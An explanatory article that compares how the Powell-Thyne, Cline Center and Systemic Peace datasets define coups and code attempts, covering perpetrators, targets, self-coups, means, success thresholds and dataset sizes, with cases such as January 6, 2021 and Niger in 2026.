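# How coups are defined and how coup datasets code attempts

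## Three definitions of a coup and the data built on them

A coup d'état is, roughly, the sudden and illegal seizure of a government by a small group of people, most often soldiers or officials who already work for it. Political scientists have kept lists of coups for more than half a century, and the lists disagree about individual events. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the United States Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the election he had lost. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois counted the attack as an attempted coup in *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022). Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) report in *Forum* that Monty and Donna Marshall, who keep the Center for Systemic Peace's coup list, classify Trump's conduct after the election as an "auto-coup" and leave auto-coups off their list. The two classifications rely on much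 the same facts but use different definitions of a coup.

The meaning of "coup" has shifted before. Powell and colleagues trace the first serious definition to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used the word for bold acts that princes commit outside the law for the common good, such as Louis XIII's campaign against the Huguenots at La Rochelle. After the French Revolution, writers began to use it for acts against rulers as well as by them, so it covered both Napoleon Bonaparte's seizure of power in 1799 and Napoleon III's closing of the National Assembly in 1851. During the Cold War, as soldiers overthrew governments across Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, many scholars narrowed the term to acts by the armed forces. Most recent global lists again include coups by civilian officials. Scholars now argue most about whether to exclude the oldest sense, in which a ruler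 breaks the law to keep or enlarge power.

### What a coup dataset records

A coup dataset is a table in which each row records one event that meets the compilers' definition. The Powell-Thyne data, which the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne began in 2011, have the shortest rows. Their codebook, *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), gives each event seven fields: the country's name and code, the year, month and day, an outcome code (1 for a failed coup, 2 for a successful one) and the main source that confirmed it.

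The Systemic Peace data also cover some consequences of coups. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, record the coup's leader and the number of people killed. They enter 999 where no report gives a number, so death totals will be inflated unless that code is removed first. They also flag successful coups that were followed by a drop of six or more points in the country's Polity score, which measures how democratic or autocratic its government is, or by a near collapse of central authority.

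The Cline Center data are the most detailed, with 29 variables for each event. According to the center's data record, these include the outcome, the kind of actor who started the event and the fate of the deposed leader. A separate 365-page document gives the sources.

Powell and Thyne also publish a version of their data with one row per country and year, as do the Marshalls, because most of the figures researchers want to compare with coups are annual. Someone studying whether coups follow recessions, for example, can join the coup column to a column of growth rates.

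Academics are the main intended users. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which introduced their data, suggested that scholars of civil war could test whether coups start wars or shorten them, and scholars of democracy could test whether coups derail it or make way for it by removing a dictator. Powell and Thyne also expected policymakers to want forecasts of which leaders were likely to fall. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force has shown that interest by sponsoring the research behind the Systemic Peace data. Journalists also use the counts, and Powell and Thyne's data page lists coverage in the *New York Times*, the BBC, *The Economist* and many other outlets.

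News stories have also cited coup data for claims the data don't support. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* page carries a correction, in Spanish and English, to stories that credited the center with documenting more than 300 cases of US involvement in coup attempts. The center never conducted such a study. Its data record whether any foreign government took part in an event, but not which one.

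### What sets a coup apart

All three datasets have to separate coups from other ways governments fall or come under attack, and Powell and Thyne draw the usual distinctions with particular care. A revolution may also bring down a government, but the mass of the population carries it out. In a civil war, large parts of the population may fight, and the fighters need no ties to the government. In a mutiny, soldiers or police revolt against their officers without challenging the chief executive, the person who holds the highest executive power in the national government. An assassination kills a leader without any wider conspiracy from inside the state to take over the government. In a self-coup, also known as an auto-coup or *autogolpe*, the sitting chief executive illegally extends his or her power.

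These distinctions also affect statistical analysis. Powell and Thyne thought that 38 events in a standard dataset of armed conflicts, maintained by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, were better described as coups. A researcher who uses that dataset to measure civil war and a coup list to explain it would, in those cases, be using an event to explain itself.

In the first days of a crisis, it can be hard to tell a coup attempt from a mutiny. On the night of August 28, 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and the airport in the capital, Niamey. According to the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026), most coups in the region target the same three places, which suggests that the soldiers were attempting one. Niger's defense minister spoke only of a "mood movement". In the Associated Press report *Inside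 the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, Asadu (2026) called it a mutiny and described how loyal troops put it down with Russian help. Powell and Thyne provisionally recorded the event as a coup attempt. Under their definition, the classification depends on whether the soldiers meant to remove the head of the junta or only to press a grievance, and the choice of targets is indirect evidence of the soldiers' intent.

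### The three definitions

Powell and Thyne define coup attempts as "illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state apparatus" that aim "to unseat the sitting executive". The people who initiate the seizure must hold a position in the military, the security services or the civilian government, and their target must be the chief executive. Because the attempt must be illegal, even heavy legal pressure on a leader to resign does not count. "Overt" means that someone made a visible move to take power, so a rumor or a plan is not enough. The definition has no minimum number of deaths, and most of the attempts that Powell and Thyne found were bloodless.

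The 2011 codebook by Powell and Thyne words the definition differently from the article, with "head of state" in place of "executive" and "unconstitutional means" in place of "illegal". In a country with a powerful prime minister and a ceremonial president or monarch, "head of state" would lead a coder to consider the wrong person. The definition on the current Powell and Thyne data page follows the article.

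The Cline Center's definition is wider on almost every point. A coup, for the Cline Center, is an "organized effort to effect sudden and irregular" removal of a national government's executive authority, or an effort to "displace the authority of the highest levels of one or more branches of government". A legislature or a supreme court can therefore be the target. Coders check an event against five criteria:

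1. Some person or persons initiated it.
2. The target has meaningful control over national policy.
3. The event is a credible threat to the leaders' hold on power.
4. The perpetrators use illegal or irregular means to seize, remove or disempower the target.
5. The effort is organized.

The last criterion rules out purely spontaneous violence, and it can take time to check. The Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021), published two days after the attack on the Capitol, concluded that the event met the first three criteria. It left the other two undecided because nobody yet knew whether the attackers wanted to change who governed or only to disrupt Congress, or how far anyone had planned the assault. By the end of the month, the Center's researchers had enough evidence to settle both.

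In the Cline Center data, the perpetrators' relationship to the government determines only the type of coup, since none of the five criteria concerns their position. A sitting chief executive who seizes the powers of the legislature carries out an auto-coup. A small group of discontented people, who may be business owners, religious leaders or ordinary civilians, carries out a dissident coup. An event can have more than one type, and the attack on the Capitol is classified as both. The Cline Center acknowledges that other researchers would classify attacks from outside the government as insurgency or civil conflict, and it leaves users to drop such events if they want a narrower list.

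Marshall and Marshall define a coup as a "forceful seizure of executive authority and office". The perpetrators must be a dissident or opposition faction "within the country's ruling or political elites", a phrase that seems to include prominent politicians who hold no office. The seizure must also bring about "a substantial change in the executive leadership and the policies of the prior regime". Neither of the other definitions has a similar condition. If it is read literally, only a successful coup can meet it, but the Marshalls also list failed attempts, plots that the authorities discovered, and alleged plots. For those entries, the definition has to describe what the perpetrators intended.

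Marshall and Marshall are also unusually open about what the Systemic Peace data exclude. They keep a separate record of forced changes of leadership that they do not regard as coups, under five headings: self-coups, removals by foreign forces, removals by rebel forces, assassinations, and resignations that leaders make under pressure. The last group includes the fall of Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak on February 11, 2011. Their *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (2016) describes how mass demonstrations led Mubarak to resign and hand executive authority to a council of generals. The Marshalls gave more weight to the demonstrations than to the transfer of power to the generals, which on its own might well have looked like a coup.

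Many events meet all three definitions. If a group of generals arrests the president, reverses the government's policies and rules for a year, all three datasets list a successful coup. If loyal troops free the president after two weeks, the Powell-Thyne and Cline Center data still list a success, but the Systemic Peace data list a failed attempt, because the Marshalls require a month in power. If instead the president sends the army to close the parliament, only the Cline Center data list a coup.

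### Coverage and size

The original Powell-Thyne data contain 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. The attempts took place in 94 countries. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12.

Powell and Thyne have updated the list regularly since, but their data page gives no running total. The best available approximation comes from an article on the news site Noon Post, which draws on their database and reports 492 attempts since the 1950s, 220 of them in Africa. That total may soon change. When Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt in August 2026, they announced that larger updates in the following weeks would lead to "substantial revisions". Any figure cited from the list therefore needs the date of the version.

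The Cline Center data are more than twice as large as the Powell-Thyne data. Version 2.2.2, released on February 17, 2026, has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies, meaning plots stopped before the perpetrators acted. Removing the conspiracies still leaves 880 events, so they explain less than half of the gap between the two datasets. Most of the rest comes from the Cline Center's wider rules on perpetrators and targets, and from differences in how the compilers searched for events.

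Which events a dataset includes also affects the apparent success rate. The claim that "half of all coups succeed" is true only if plots are excluded. Realized coups make up 41 percent of all events in the Cline Center data, but 54 percent of those in which the perpetrators went beyond plotting. The comparable rate in the original Powell-Thyne data is just under 50 percent.

Growth in the Cline Center's total does not reliably show whether coups are becoming more common. The first version, in 2013, covered 1945 to 2005, and version 2.0.0 extended the period to 2019. In December 2022 the dataset had 975 events, including 188 conspiracies. The total has risen by 186 since then, and conspiracies account for half of the increase. More than half of the new entries came from searching other scholars' lists rather than from new events.

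The Systemic Peace data run from 1946 to 2021. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page*, they cover only independent countries with at least 500,000 people, of which there were 167 in 2021. This excludes small island states such as the Seychelles, which has around 100,000 people and where Powell and Thyne record a coup in 1977. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, but progressively less confident about failed attempts, plots and alleged plots, so a single total for the whole list would mix reliable figures with doubtful ones.

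The table compares the rules that Powell and Thyne, the Cline Center and Marshall and Marshall apply.

| Test | Powell-Thyne data | Cline Center data | Systemic Peace data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | State insiders, military or civilian | Anyone, inside or outside the government | A dissident or opposition faction of the ruling or political elites |
| Target | The chief executive | The executive, or the top level of any branch of national government | Executive authority and office |
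| Means | Illegal and overt; violence not necessary | Illegal or irregular, sudden and organized | Forceful seizure |
| Plots | Out | In, as conspiracies | In, with separate codes for discovered and alleged plots |
| Self-coups | Out | In, as auto-coups | Out of the coup list, but on a separate record |
| Success | Perpetrators hold power for at least seven days | The target loses its authority; no minimum period | The new executive exercises effective authority for at least one month |

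## Who may carry out a coup

A coder deciding whether an event is a coup can sensibly start with the perpetrators, because reporters can often identify them before anyone knows what they wanted or whether they will stay in power. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, an event is not a coup if nobody who began the seizure held a position in the state, so the coder need not consider the target or outcome of such an event.

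Powell and Thyne checked reported events against their definition of a coup. They rejected 214 because of who was involved, about a quarter of all the events they rejected. They classed 153 of these as insurgencies, 43 as popular protests and 18 as efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries. They explain in their codebook that most of the insurgencies and protests involved nobody from the state apparatus.

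### Fourteen earlier studies

Powell and Thyne began by comparing the definitions in 14 earlier studies. Six of these count only soldiers or security forces as perpetrators, and a seventh, by Erika Moreno and colleagues, counts both military leaders and sitting executives, which brings in self-coups. Samuel Finer's *The Man on Horseback* limits perpetrators to "the armed forces". William Thompson and Gavin Kennedy counted only regular troops, while Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer wrote of small military coalitions. Tormod Lunde added the security forces, and Patrick McGowan also named the police. A coup led by a police chief would therefore count under McGowan's definition but not Thompson's.

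Four of the 14 studies include coups by people outside the government. Morris Janowitz required only that the perpetrators be "organized factions", and Gregor Ferguson listed soldiers, politicians and mercenaries as possible perpetrators. Charles Taylor and David Jodice accepted cliques, parties and factions from inside or outside the government. Arthur Banks did not restrict who the perpetrators could be, and he included revolutions.

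The other three studies use intermediate rules. Edward Luttwak required that a segment of the state apparatus carry out the coup, Rosemary O'Kane accepted both civilians and soldiers, and the Marshalls required a faction of the elites. Powell and Thyne also chose a middle position. They count only coups by state insiders and give three reasons for this restriction.

### The case for requiring insiders

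Powell and Thyne worried most that a broad rule would mix coups with mass revolts and civil wars. In 1981 the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla coalition, launched its first major offensive against the government of El Salvador and urged soldiers to defect. Powell and Thyne rejected the offensive as a candidate event because no part of the government helped the rebels. They also rejected the student riots in South Korea in March 1960, which eventually led President Syngman Rhee to resign.

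Such mistakes can affect research. John Londregan and Keith Poole, among others, used Taylor and Jodice's data to test theories of coups, although Taylor and Jodice had noted that their measure did not match the classical definition of a coup.

Powell and Thyne's figures suggest, however, that a narrow definition is not enough to keep rebels off a list. Insurgencies make up 43 percent of the events they rejected from the list by Moreno and colleagues and a third of those they rejected from Thompson's, although both definitions exclude rebels. They rejected no insurgencies from Janowitz's list, which has one of the loosest definitions. How carefully coders apply a definition seems to matter at least as much as its wording.

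A definition could also exclude civil wars by limiting the number of participants. In 1972 Donald Morrison and Hugh Stevenson required that coups take place "without overt mass participation", and Ferguson, McGowan and the Marshalls later adopted the condition. Ferguson could therefore count a coup by a few mercenaries and still leave out a revolution. The risk of confusing coups with civil wars is a good reason to exclude large movements, but not to exclude a dozen armed civilians who storm a palace.

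Luttwak's definition suggests a better reason to exclude outsiders. In that definition, quoted in *A Coup At the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022), plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and then use it to take control of the rest. Soldiers and officials are used to obeying orders from insiders, so a few insiders may be able to take over a whole state, while outsiders first have to defeat the state's forces or win them over. If coups work as Luttwak describes, attempts by insiders and outsiders probably have different causes and chances of success, so a researcher who pools them may learn little about either.

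Powell and Thyne's second reason is that counting only military coups would make coups appear to succeed more often than they do. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led a coup attempt that failed because he could not win enough support in the military. A coder who accepts only military coups would drop a civilian-led attempt like Dia's if soldiers stayed out and it failed, but could count it as military if soldiers joined and it succeeded.

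This argument is sound, but the effect is probably small. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 and found that civilians led only a small number. About half of the attempts in the original Powell-Thyne data failed, so soldiers must have led most of the failures too. Powell and Thyne therefore overstate the problem when they warn that a military-only rule would tend to select "only successful coup attempts".

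Powell and Thyne's third reason for an insider rule is that it separates coups from foreign invasions. They allow foreigners a supporting role. The 1953 coup against Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, would probably not have happened without the CIA, but Iranians carried it out, so it counts as a coup. The fall of Uganda's ruler Idi Amin in 1979 does not, because the Tanzanian army drove him out. Marshall and Marshall also exclude Amin's fall and list it with seven other removals by foreign forces. Their rule excludes any removal to which invading forces gave "crucial support", even if local fighters took part.

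These rules are harder to apply when foreign troops act with a local politician. On September 20, 1979, French paratroopers led the overthrow of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic, in alliance with the former president David Dacko. The Powell-Thyne data list this as a successful coup. Coders at Penn State University reviewed the list for the *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators Supplementary Coup Data Appendix* and decided that it was not a coup because Dacko had already broken with the regime. Powell and Thyne's reasoning about Uganda leads to the same result, since the French troops look like the main actors. However, the Marshalls do not include the event among their foreign removals.

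The killing of a leader may also be coded as a coup or not depending on whether the killers were insiders. Powell and Thyne count the 1958 killing of King Faisal II of Iraq because the killers belonged to a conspiracy within the state. They exclude the April 1994 killing of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, because they consider it an attack from outside the government. But who shot down Habyarimana's plane is still disputed, and the Penn State appendix lists a successful coup in Rwanda on April 7, 1994, with Habyarimana as the ousted leader. A coder who counts only coups by insiders has to judge who was responsible in such a case.

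### At least one serving soldier

The Penn State coders have a narrower rule than Powell and Thyne. At least one participant must currently belong to the military or security apparatus and have a publicly acknowledged rank or title there; a cabinet post is not enough. Civilians may take part, so a prime minister who acts with one army captain meets the requirement. Dia's attempt would count if any serving soldier had acted on his behalf. The rule could still exclude civilian attempts that fail for lack of military support, but fewer of them than a rule that requires soldiers to start the coup.

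The coders also use the perpetrators' identity to judge what a coup would have changed. A reshuffling coup removes the leader but leaves the same group in power, while a regime change coup removes the ruling group as well. The appendix lists 78 successful coups in autocracies from 1970 to 2006, of which 40 were reshuffling coups and 38 regime change coups.

For failed attempts, the coders have to estimate what would have happened if the coup had succeeded. They look at whether the main perpetrators were junior officers, relatives of the leader, members of the leader's ethnic group or people from outside the regime's elite. In April 1970, for example, Colonel Octave Cayard used three Haitian Coast Guard cutters to shell President François Duvalier's palace. Cayard was a serving officer, so the event counts as a coup attempt. The coders classed it as an attempted regime change, partly because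 Duvalier had taken influence away from Cayard's branch of the military. They assumed from this that Cayard would have shut the Duvalier family out of a new government. They acknowledge that such decisions can be subjective.

In *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) built a global dataset called Colpus around the distinction between regime change coups and reshuffling coups. They argued that no existing global list recorded who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime. When they tested one of the best-known explanations for coups, they found that poverty predicts regime change coups but not reshuffling coups. Researchers who combine the two types could therefore wrongly conclude that poverty makes all coups more likely.

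The same scholars' *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* documents more than 582 coup attempts in 108 countries over 75 years. That is well above the total in the original Powell-Thyne data but far below the Cline Center's count of 880 events that went beyond plotting.

### Who belongs to the elite

Powell and Thyne and the Marshalls both use the word "elites", which leaves it unclear whether low-ranking soldiers count. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) distinguish coups "from above", by leading officers, from coups "from below", by lower- and middle-ranking officers, whom they place outside the political elite. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre found that soldiers of these ranks lead a substantial share of coups.

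A strict reading of "elites" would exclude many well-known cases. In 1980, for instance, Master Sergeant Samuel Doe overthrew President William Tolbert of Liberia. The Powell-Thyne data include that coup. In explaining their rule, Powell and Thyne treat members of the military and security services as insiders and set no minimum rank.

Powell and Thyne would not count a coup that opposition politicians who hold no office carried out alone, because these politicians are not state insiders. The Marshalls' definition may include them, because it refers to a faction within the "ruling or political elites", and "political" would add little if it covered only people who already govern.

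The Marshalls' treatment of alleged plots also supports the broader reading. They note that governments often use such allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders. Recording these accusations as alleged coup plots would be odd if their definition excluded opposition leaders. But Powell and Thyne considered the Marshalls' definition one of the two closest to their own, which suggests that they read it as limiting coups to insiders.

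The Marshalls' other exclusions often rule out an event regardless of whether its leader belonged to the political elite. Víctor Paz Estenssoro won Bolivia's 1951 presidential election, which was annulled, and was in exile when his party led the uprising that overthrew the government in April 1952. He clearly belonged to the political elite, but the Marshalls record the event as a removal by rebel forces. In Georgia in 2003, the former justice minister Mikheil Saakashvili led mass protests that forced out President Eduard Shevardnadze, and the Marshalls record this as a resignation under pressure.

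The phrase would matter most if a few politicians who held no office seized the government without the support of a popular uprising. The Marshalls' wording probably covers such a group, but a researcher who counts the event as a coup should explain that this is an interpretation.

### The Cline Center's types

The Cline Center's classification of the January 6 attack shows how the perpetrators' identity affects only the type of coup. Three weeks after the attack, *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021) classed it only as an attempted dissident coup. The Center's researchers explained that clear evidence of executive branch involvement would also make it an attempted auto-coup. By December 2022 they had that evidence and added the second type.

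The Cline Center's codebook lists ten types of coup. The table condenses their descriptions, which the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv reproduces in *List of coups and coup attempts* from an edition of the codebook that covers 1945 to 2019.

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Military | Soldiers who are not part of a ruling junta. Police, security forces and retired officers do not qualify. |
| Dissident | A small group of discontented people, including former military or government leaders, religious leaders, legislators and civilians |
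| Rebel | An organized armed group that has broken with the government and is fighting its forces |
| Palace | A faction within the executive, such as ministers or members of a ruling junta |
| Foreign-backed | A foreign power as the driving force, often with local partners |
| Auto-coup | A sitting chief executive who takes extraordinary powers illegally or disables other branches of government |
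| Forced resignation | A chief executive who resigns under an imminent threat of illegal removal |
| Popular revolt | Mass unrest that brings down a leader, or leads elites to remove the leader irregularly to satisfy the public |
| Counter-coup | Members of the previous regime who remove the new leaders within a month of a successful coup |
| Other | Perpetrators who fit no other type or whose identity is unknown |

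The "military" and "palace" types describe who acted, while "forced resignation" describes how the leader left office, which is one reason types can overlap. The codebook does not name business owners separately, so they come under the dissident type as civilians.

Such a broad definition includes insurgencies. Rebel coups are defined as those carried out by armed groups already fighting the government. SamuelRiv's copy of the Cline Center's event list has successful rebel coups on September 27, 1996, when the Taliban captured Kabul, and on January 22, 2015, when Houthi militiamen forced out Yemen's government. The Marshalls record both events as removals by rebel forces, not coups.

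The Cline Center has also searched for events that narrower lists leave out. It reports that its January 2025 update added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Powell and Thyne discarded events for several reasons, so some of the 66 may have been plots or self-coups by insiders. The Center added another 47 events from Colpus in February 2026.

The Cline Center leaves it to users to filter out insurgencies, which is reasonable, because it is easier to remove events from a broad list than to find those that a narrow list omits. But the types do not correspond exactly to Powell and Thyne's distinction between insiders and outsiders:

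- Legislators come under the dissident type, although a sitting legislator arguably belongs to the state.
- Police officers and members of the security forces are insiders for Powell and Thyne, but they fit neither the military type nor the dissident type. A coup by ordinary police officers would probably come under "other", together with coups by unidentified people.
- A popular revolt can include a removal by members of the elite.

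Deleting every dissident coup would also remove events in which dissidents acted with soldiers. A user who wants something close to the Powell-Thyne data should keep every event with a military or palace type. The user should then read the sources for the dissident, rebel, foreign-backed, popular and other events, because insiders may have taken part in some of them. The user should also check the remaining types, since a forced resignation may have no other label to identify the perpetrators. The user would also need to remove plots and events with the wrong target.

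Filtering also depends on accurate labels. In December 2022 the Center added information on the perpetrators to 46 events. In the same update it accidentally dropped the dissident label from the January 6 attack, which it restored a week later. Anyone who filtered the data by type that week would have found the attack listed only as an auto-coup.

### Former, new and partial insiders

Retired and dismissed officers no longer hold a position in the state, but they may still have friends in the military. Officers who were dismissed or defected earlier do not satisfy the Penn State coders' rule on their own, but they can still lead a coup if serving soldiers help to plan or carry it out. The coders reject an attempt if military units join only after it is under way, so they need to know when the soldiers joined, which news reports may not make clear.

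The Cline Center's codebook classifies former officers as dissidents, but its data do not always seem to follow that rule. On December 30, 2014, Lamin Sanneh, a former head of the presidential guard, led an attempt to overthrow President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia. The Cline Center codes this attempt only as military. That label would be correct if serving soldiers also helped initiate the attempt, but Sanneh's former position alone would not justify it.

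Some scholars count former insiders as possible coup perpetrators. Powell and colleagues quote a definition by Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode that covers actors "previously linked to the state apparatus", which could include a retired general acting alone. But the phrase sets no time limit, so read literally it would also cover someone who left a junior government job 30 years earlier.

The date of a minister's dismissal can affect how a dataset classifies the minister. Suppose a president learns of a plot and dismisses the interior minister on Monday, and the minister's armed supporters attack the palace on Tuesday. Under the Cline Center's rules, the dismissal changes the minister's type from palace to dissident. It makes no difference under the Penn State rule, because a cabinet post was never enough to qualify. The Marshalls would probably still regard the minister as part of the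 political elite.

Powell and Thyne's definition gives the least satisfying result. They do not count plotting as an attempt, so the event begins on Tuesday, when the minister is no longer in office. The attack would then count only if someone still in the state helped to begin it. Yet the minister may have made all the arrangements while in office, and it seems artificial to say the attack is not a coup just because the president dismissed the minister a day earlier.

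Peace agreements can formally turn rebels into insiders. To count a former rebel in the army as a member of the military, the Penn State coders require that someone from the same rebel group hold a formal position in the government, such as a ministry or vice presidency. Integration into the army can be nominal, so the former rebel may still take orders from an old commander.

The coders count allied warlords only if they have a publicly known rank in the military or security services. Their example is the tribal militias that supported President Najibullah in Afghanistan. The militia leaders kept command in practice, but they held military ranks and reported to the army or the intelligence service.

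This approach could change how some rebel victories are classified. In March 2013 the Séléka rebel coalition captured the capital of the Central African Republic, two months after signing a power-sharing agreement. The Marshalls record this as a removal by rebel forces. Under the Penn State rule, a coder would have to find out whether Séléka had posts in the government and whether any of the fighters who took the capital had joined the army under the agreement. If both were true, the rebels could count as members of the military.

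The definitions are less clear about private contractors, who may guard a president every day without belonging to the army or the police. The Penn State rule excludes them unless they have an official rank or title in the security services. The Cline Center could classify them as dissidents or as "other".

If palace guards working under a government contract attempted a coup, Powell and Thyne would have to decide whether the contract made the guards part of the state apparatus. Their definition excludes efforts by mercenaries, but it groups them with efforts by foreign governments as "external", which poorly describes guards who already work inside the palace. The problem largely disappears if the guards act with a serving colonel, whose participation would meet both Powell and Thyne's criteria and those of the Penn State coders.

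## Which target and which means make it a coup

Once coders know who began an event, they establish whom it targeted. Powell and Thyne rejected 46 candidate events because nobody had challenged the chief executive's position. In 1959, for example, the Argentine military forced President Arturo Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office. In December 1964, military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but they did not try to remove President Phan Khac Suu. Both events would pass Powell and Thyne's test for perpetrators because soldiers carried them out.

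Their target rule separates coups from milder forms of pressure, such as when Nepalese police revolted over poor food rations but never threatened the prime minister. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, because news reports usually show whether anyone tried to remove a leader. A coder would struggle to judge how much power a president lost by losing a cabinet.

The 14 earlier definitions that Powell and Thyne collected describe the target in different ways, although Powell and Thyne write that scholars hardly disagree about it. Only two of the definitions name the chief executive. Most refer to a "government" or a "regime", which could include a cabinet or a legislature.

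The Cline Center also accepts other branches of government as targets, so it would probably count the South Vietnamese purge, in which the generals dissolved a legislature. Argentina is harder to classify because a coder would have to decide whether ministers belong to the "highest levels" of the executive branch. The Cline Center's wider rule makes more work for coders, but it can include cases where soldiers take over a government and keep the president as a figurehead.

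Even the narrower rule can be hard to apply when two people share executive power. For Senegal in 1962, Powell and Thyne record a failed attempt by Prime Minister Mamadou Dia, while Marshall and Marshall list a self-coup by President Léopold Sédar Senghor that December. Both entries could be correct if Dia tried to seize power and Senghor then used the crisis to enlarge his own power. A researcher who read only one list would get a very different idea of who broke the rules, depending on which list it was.

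### Self-coups

A self-coup cannot meet Powell and Thyne's definition, because the definition requires an attempt to unseat the chief executive, and in a self-coup the chief executive is the one acting. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their candidate events. These probably overlap with their other categories of rejected events, because those categories already account for almost all of the roughly 800 rejections.

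The Marshalls record self-coups separately, under an indicator called AGCOUP in their annual data. It covers cases in which a ruling executive, usually an elected one, subverts the constitutional order and imposes an autocratic regime. Marshall and Marshall name 39 cases between 1951 and 2018. These include familiar examples, such as President Alberto Fujimori's seizure of power in Peru in April 1992, and more surprising ones, such as Charles de Gaulle in France in June 1958 and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore in August 1965. Because the executive must impose an autocratic regime, the indicator seems to leave out self-coups that fail. The Cline Center includes both failed and successful self-coups among its auto-coups.

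The best argument for excluding self-coups is that they work differently from attempts to remove a leader. Erica De Bruin, in the forum by Powell and colleagues, points out that many measures leaders take to prevent coups offer no protection against other attacks on democracy. Splitting the army into rival units may stop a general from overthrowing a president, for example, but it does little to stop the president from closing parliament.

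Self-coups also succeed more often than coups. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counted 110 attempted self-coups from 1945 to 2024, of which 87 (79 percent) succeeded. By Zhu's count, the Powell-Thyne data include 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded. Counting self-coups as coups would by itself raise the combined success rate to about 55 percent. Zhu also found that leaders who extended their rule through a self-coup tended to stay in power longer than leaders who came to office through a coup.

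Zhu nevertheless argues for studying coups and self-coups together, each under its own definition. Both break the rules for transferring power, a coup by removing the current leader and a self-coup by keeping the next one from taking over. If self-coups succeed more often than coups and bring longer rule, that may help explain why ambitious leaders attempt them. Testing this idea requires data on both.

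Another argument for including self-coups is that keeping a leader in power against the popular will may endanger democracy more than removing one, as Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba suggest in the same forum. Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou acknowledge in their introduction to the forum that narrow definitions have led scholars to neglect important events that only just fail to qualify as coups.

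Researchers disagree on what a self-coup is. Zhu counts one only if a leader refuses a mandated transfer of power. A president who closed the legislature, ruled by decree and then left office on schedule would have carried out a self-coup under the Cline Center's definition but not under Zhu's. De Bruin asks what it means to target a legislature. An executive might close it with soldiers, replace some of its members, or threaten them until they vote as the executive wants, and definitions rarely specify which of these acts count.

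Gradual seizures of power are also hard to classify. Smith and Borba describe Nicolás Maduro's consolidation of power in Venezuela as lasting from 2014 to 2021, while the Marshalls date his self-coup to August 2017. The Cline Center requires a coup to be "sudden", so its coders would also have to find one decisive step in that process or leave the case out.

A separate record of self-coups can show how they and other coups affect each other. The Marshalls list a self-coup by President Mamadou Tandja of Niger in May 2009, and soldiers overthrew him in 2010. In Turkey, a failed military coup against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came first, and the Marshalls date his self-coup to the same month, July 2016. Researchers can also find such sequences in the Cline Center data, which have a separate column for auto-coups, according to the variable list in *coups*, a version of the data for the statistical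 software R. Being able to separate self-coups from other coups therefore matters more to users than whether self-coups appear on the main list.

To avoid the argument over the word "coup," Smith and Borba propose classifying events by whether they remove a leader or keep one in power, and by how openly they break the constitution. The table summarizes their scheme.

| | Constitutional procedures, used aggressively | Gray area | Openly unconstitutional |
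|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the executive | Congress removes Martín Vizcarra, Peru 2020 | Evo Morales resigns after protests and army pressure, Bolivia 2019 | Military coup, Argentina 1976 |
| Keeps the executive in power | Donald Trump presses the Electoral College, United States 2020 | Maduro consolidates power, Venezuela 2014–2021 | Fujimori's self-coup, Peru 1992 |

Powell and Thyne look for events in the top right cell. The Cline Center also includes those in the bottom right, and its term "extra-legal" could include some from the middle column. A coder using any of the three datasets has to decide how far an event departed from the constitution, which is often harder than identifying its target.

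### Illegal, forceful or irregular

Many coups are "illegal" (Powell and Thyne's term), "forceful" (the Marshalls') and "irregular" (the Cline Center's, which covers illegal and extra-legal acts), because soldiers who storm a palace generally break the law and use force. But the three terms do not always apply together. Suppose a vice president forges a medical report to have the president declared unfit for office. That is illegal and irregular but hardly forceful, so it would probably meet the requirements of Powell and Thyne and the Cline Center but not those of the Marshalls. Or suppose a parliament lawfully impeaches a president, who refuses to leave until the police carry him out. This removal is forceful but lawful. The Marshalls' wording does not clearly exclude it, although they list several impeachments as resignations under pressure rather than coups.

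"Extra-legal" presumably covers acts that the law neither allows nor clearly forbids. If a president and vice president die at the same time and the constitution names no further successor, a general who takes charge might not break any specific rule. The Cline Center's coders could call that irregular, while Powell and Thyne's coders would first have to decide whether it was illegal.

None of the datasets requires deaths for an event to count as a coup. Powell and Thyne explain that a minimum number of deaths would risk confusing coups with civil wars, which researchers commonly identify by counting battle deaths. A threshold would also tend to exclude coups whose plotters had so much support that nobody resisted, although those may be the most effective. Users who want only violent coups can select them with the Marshalls' death counts.

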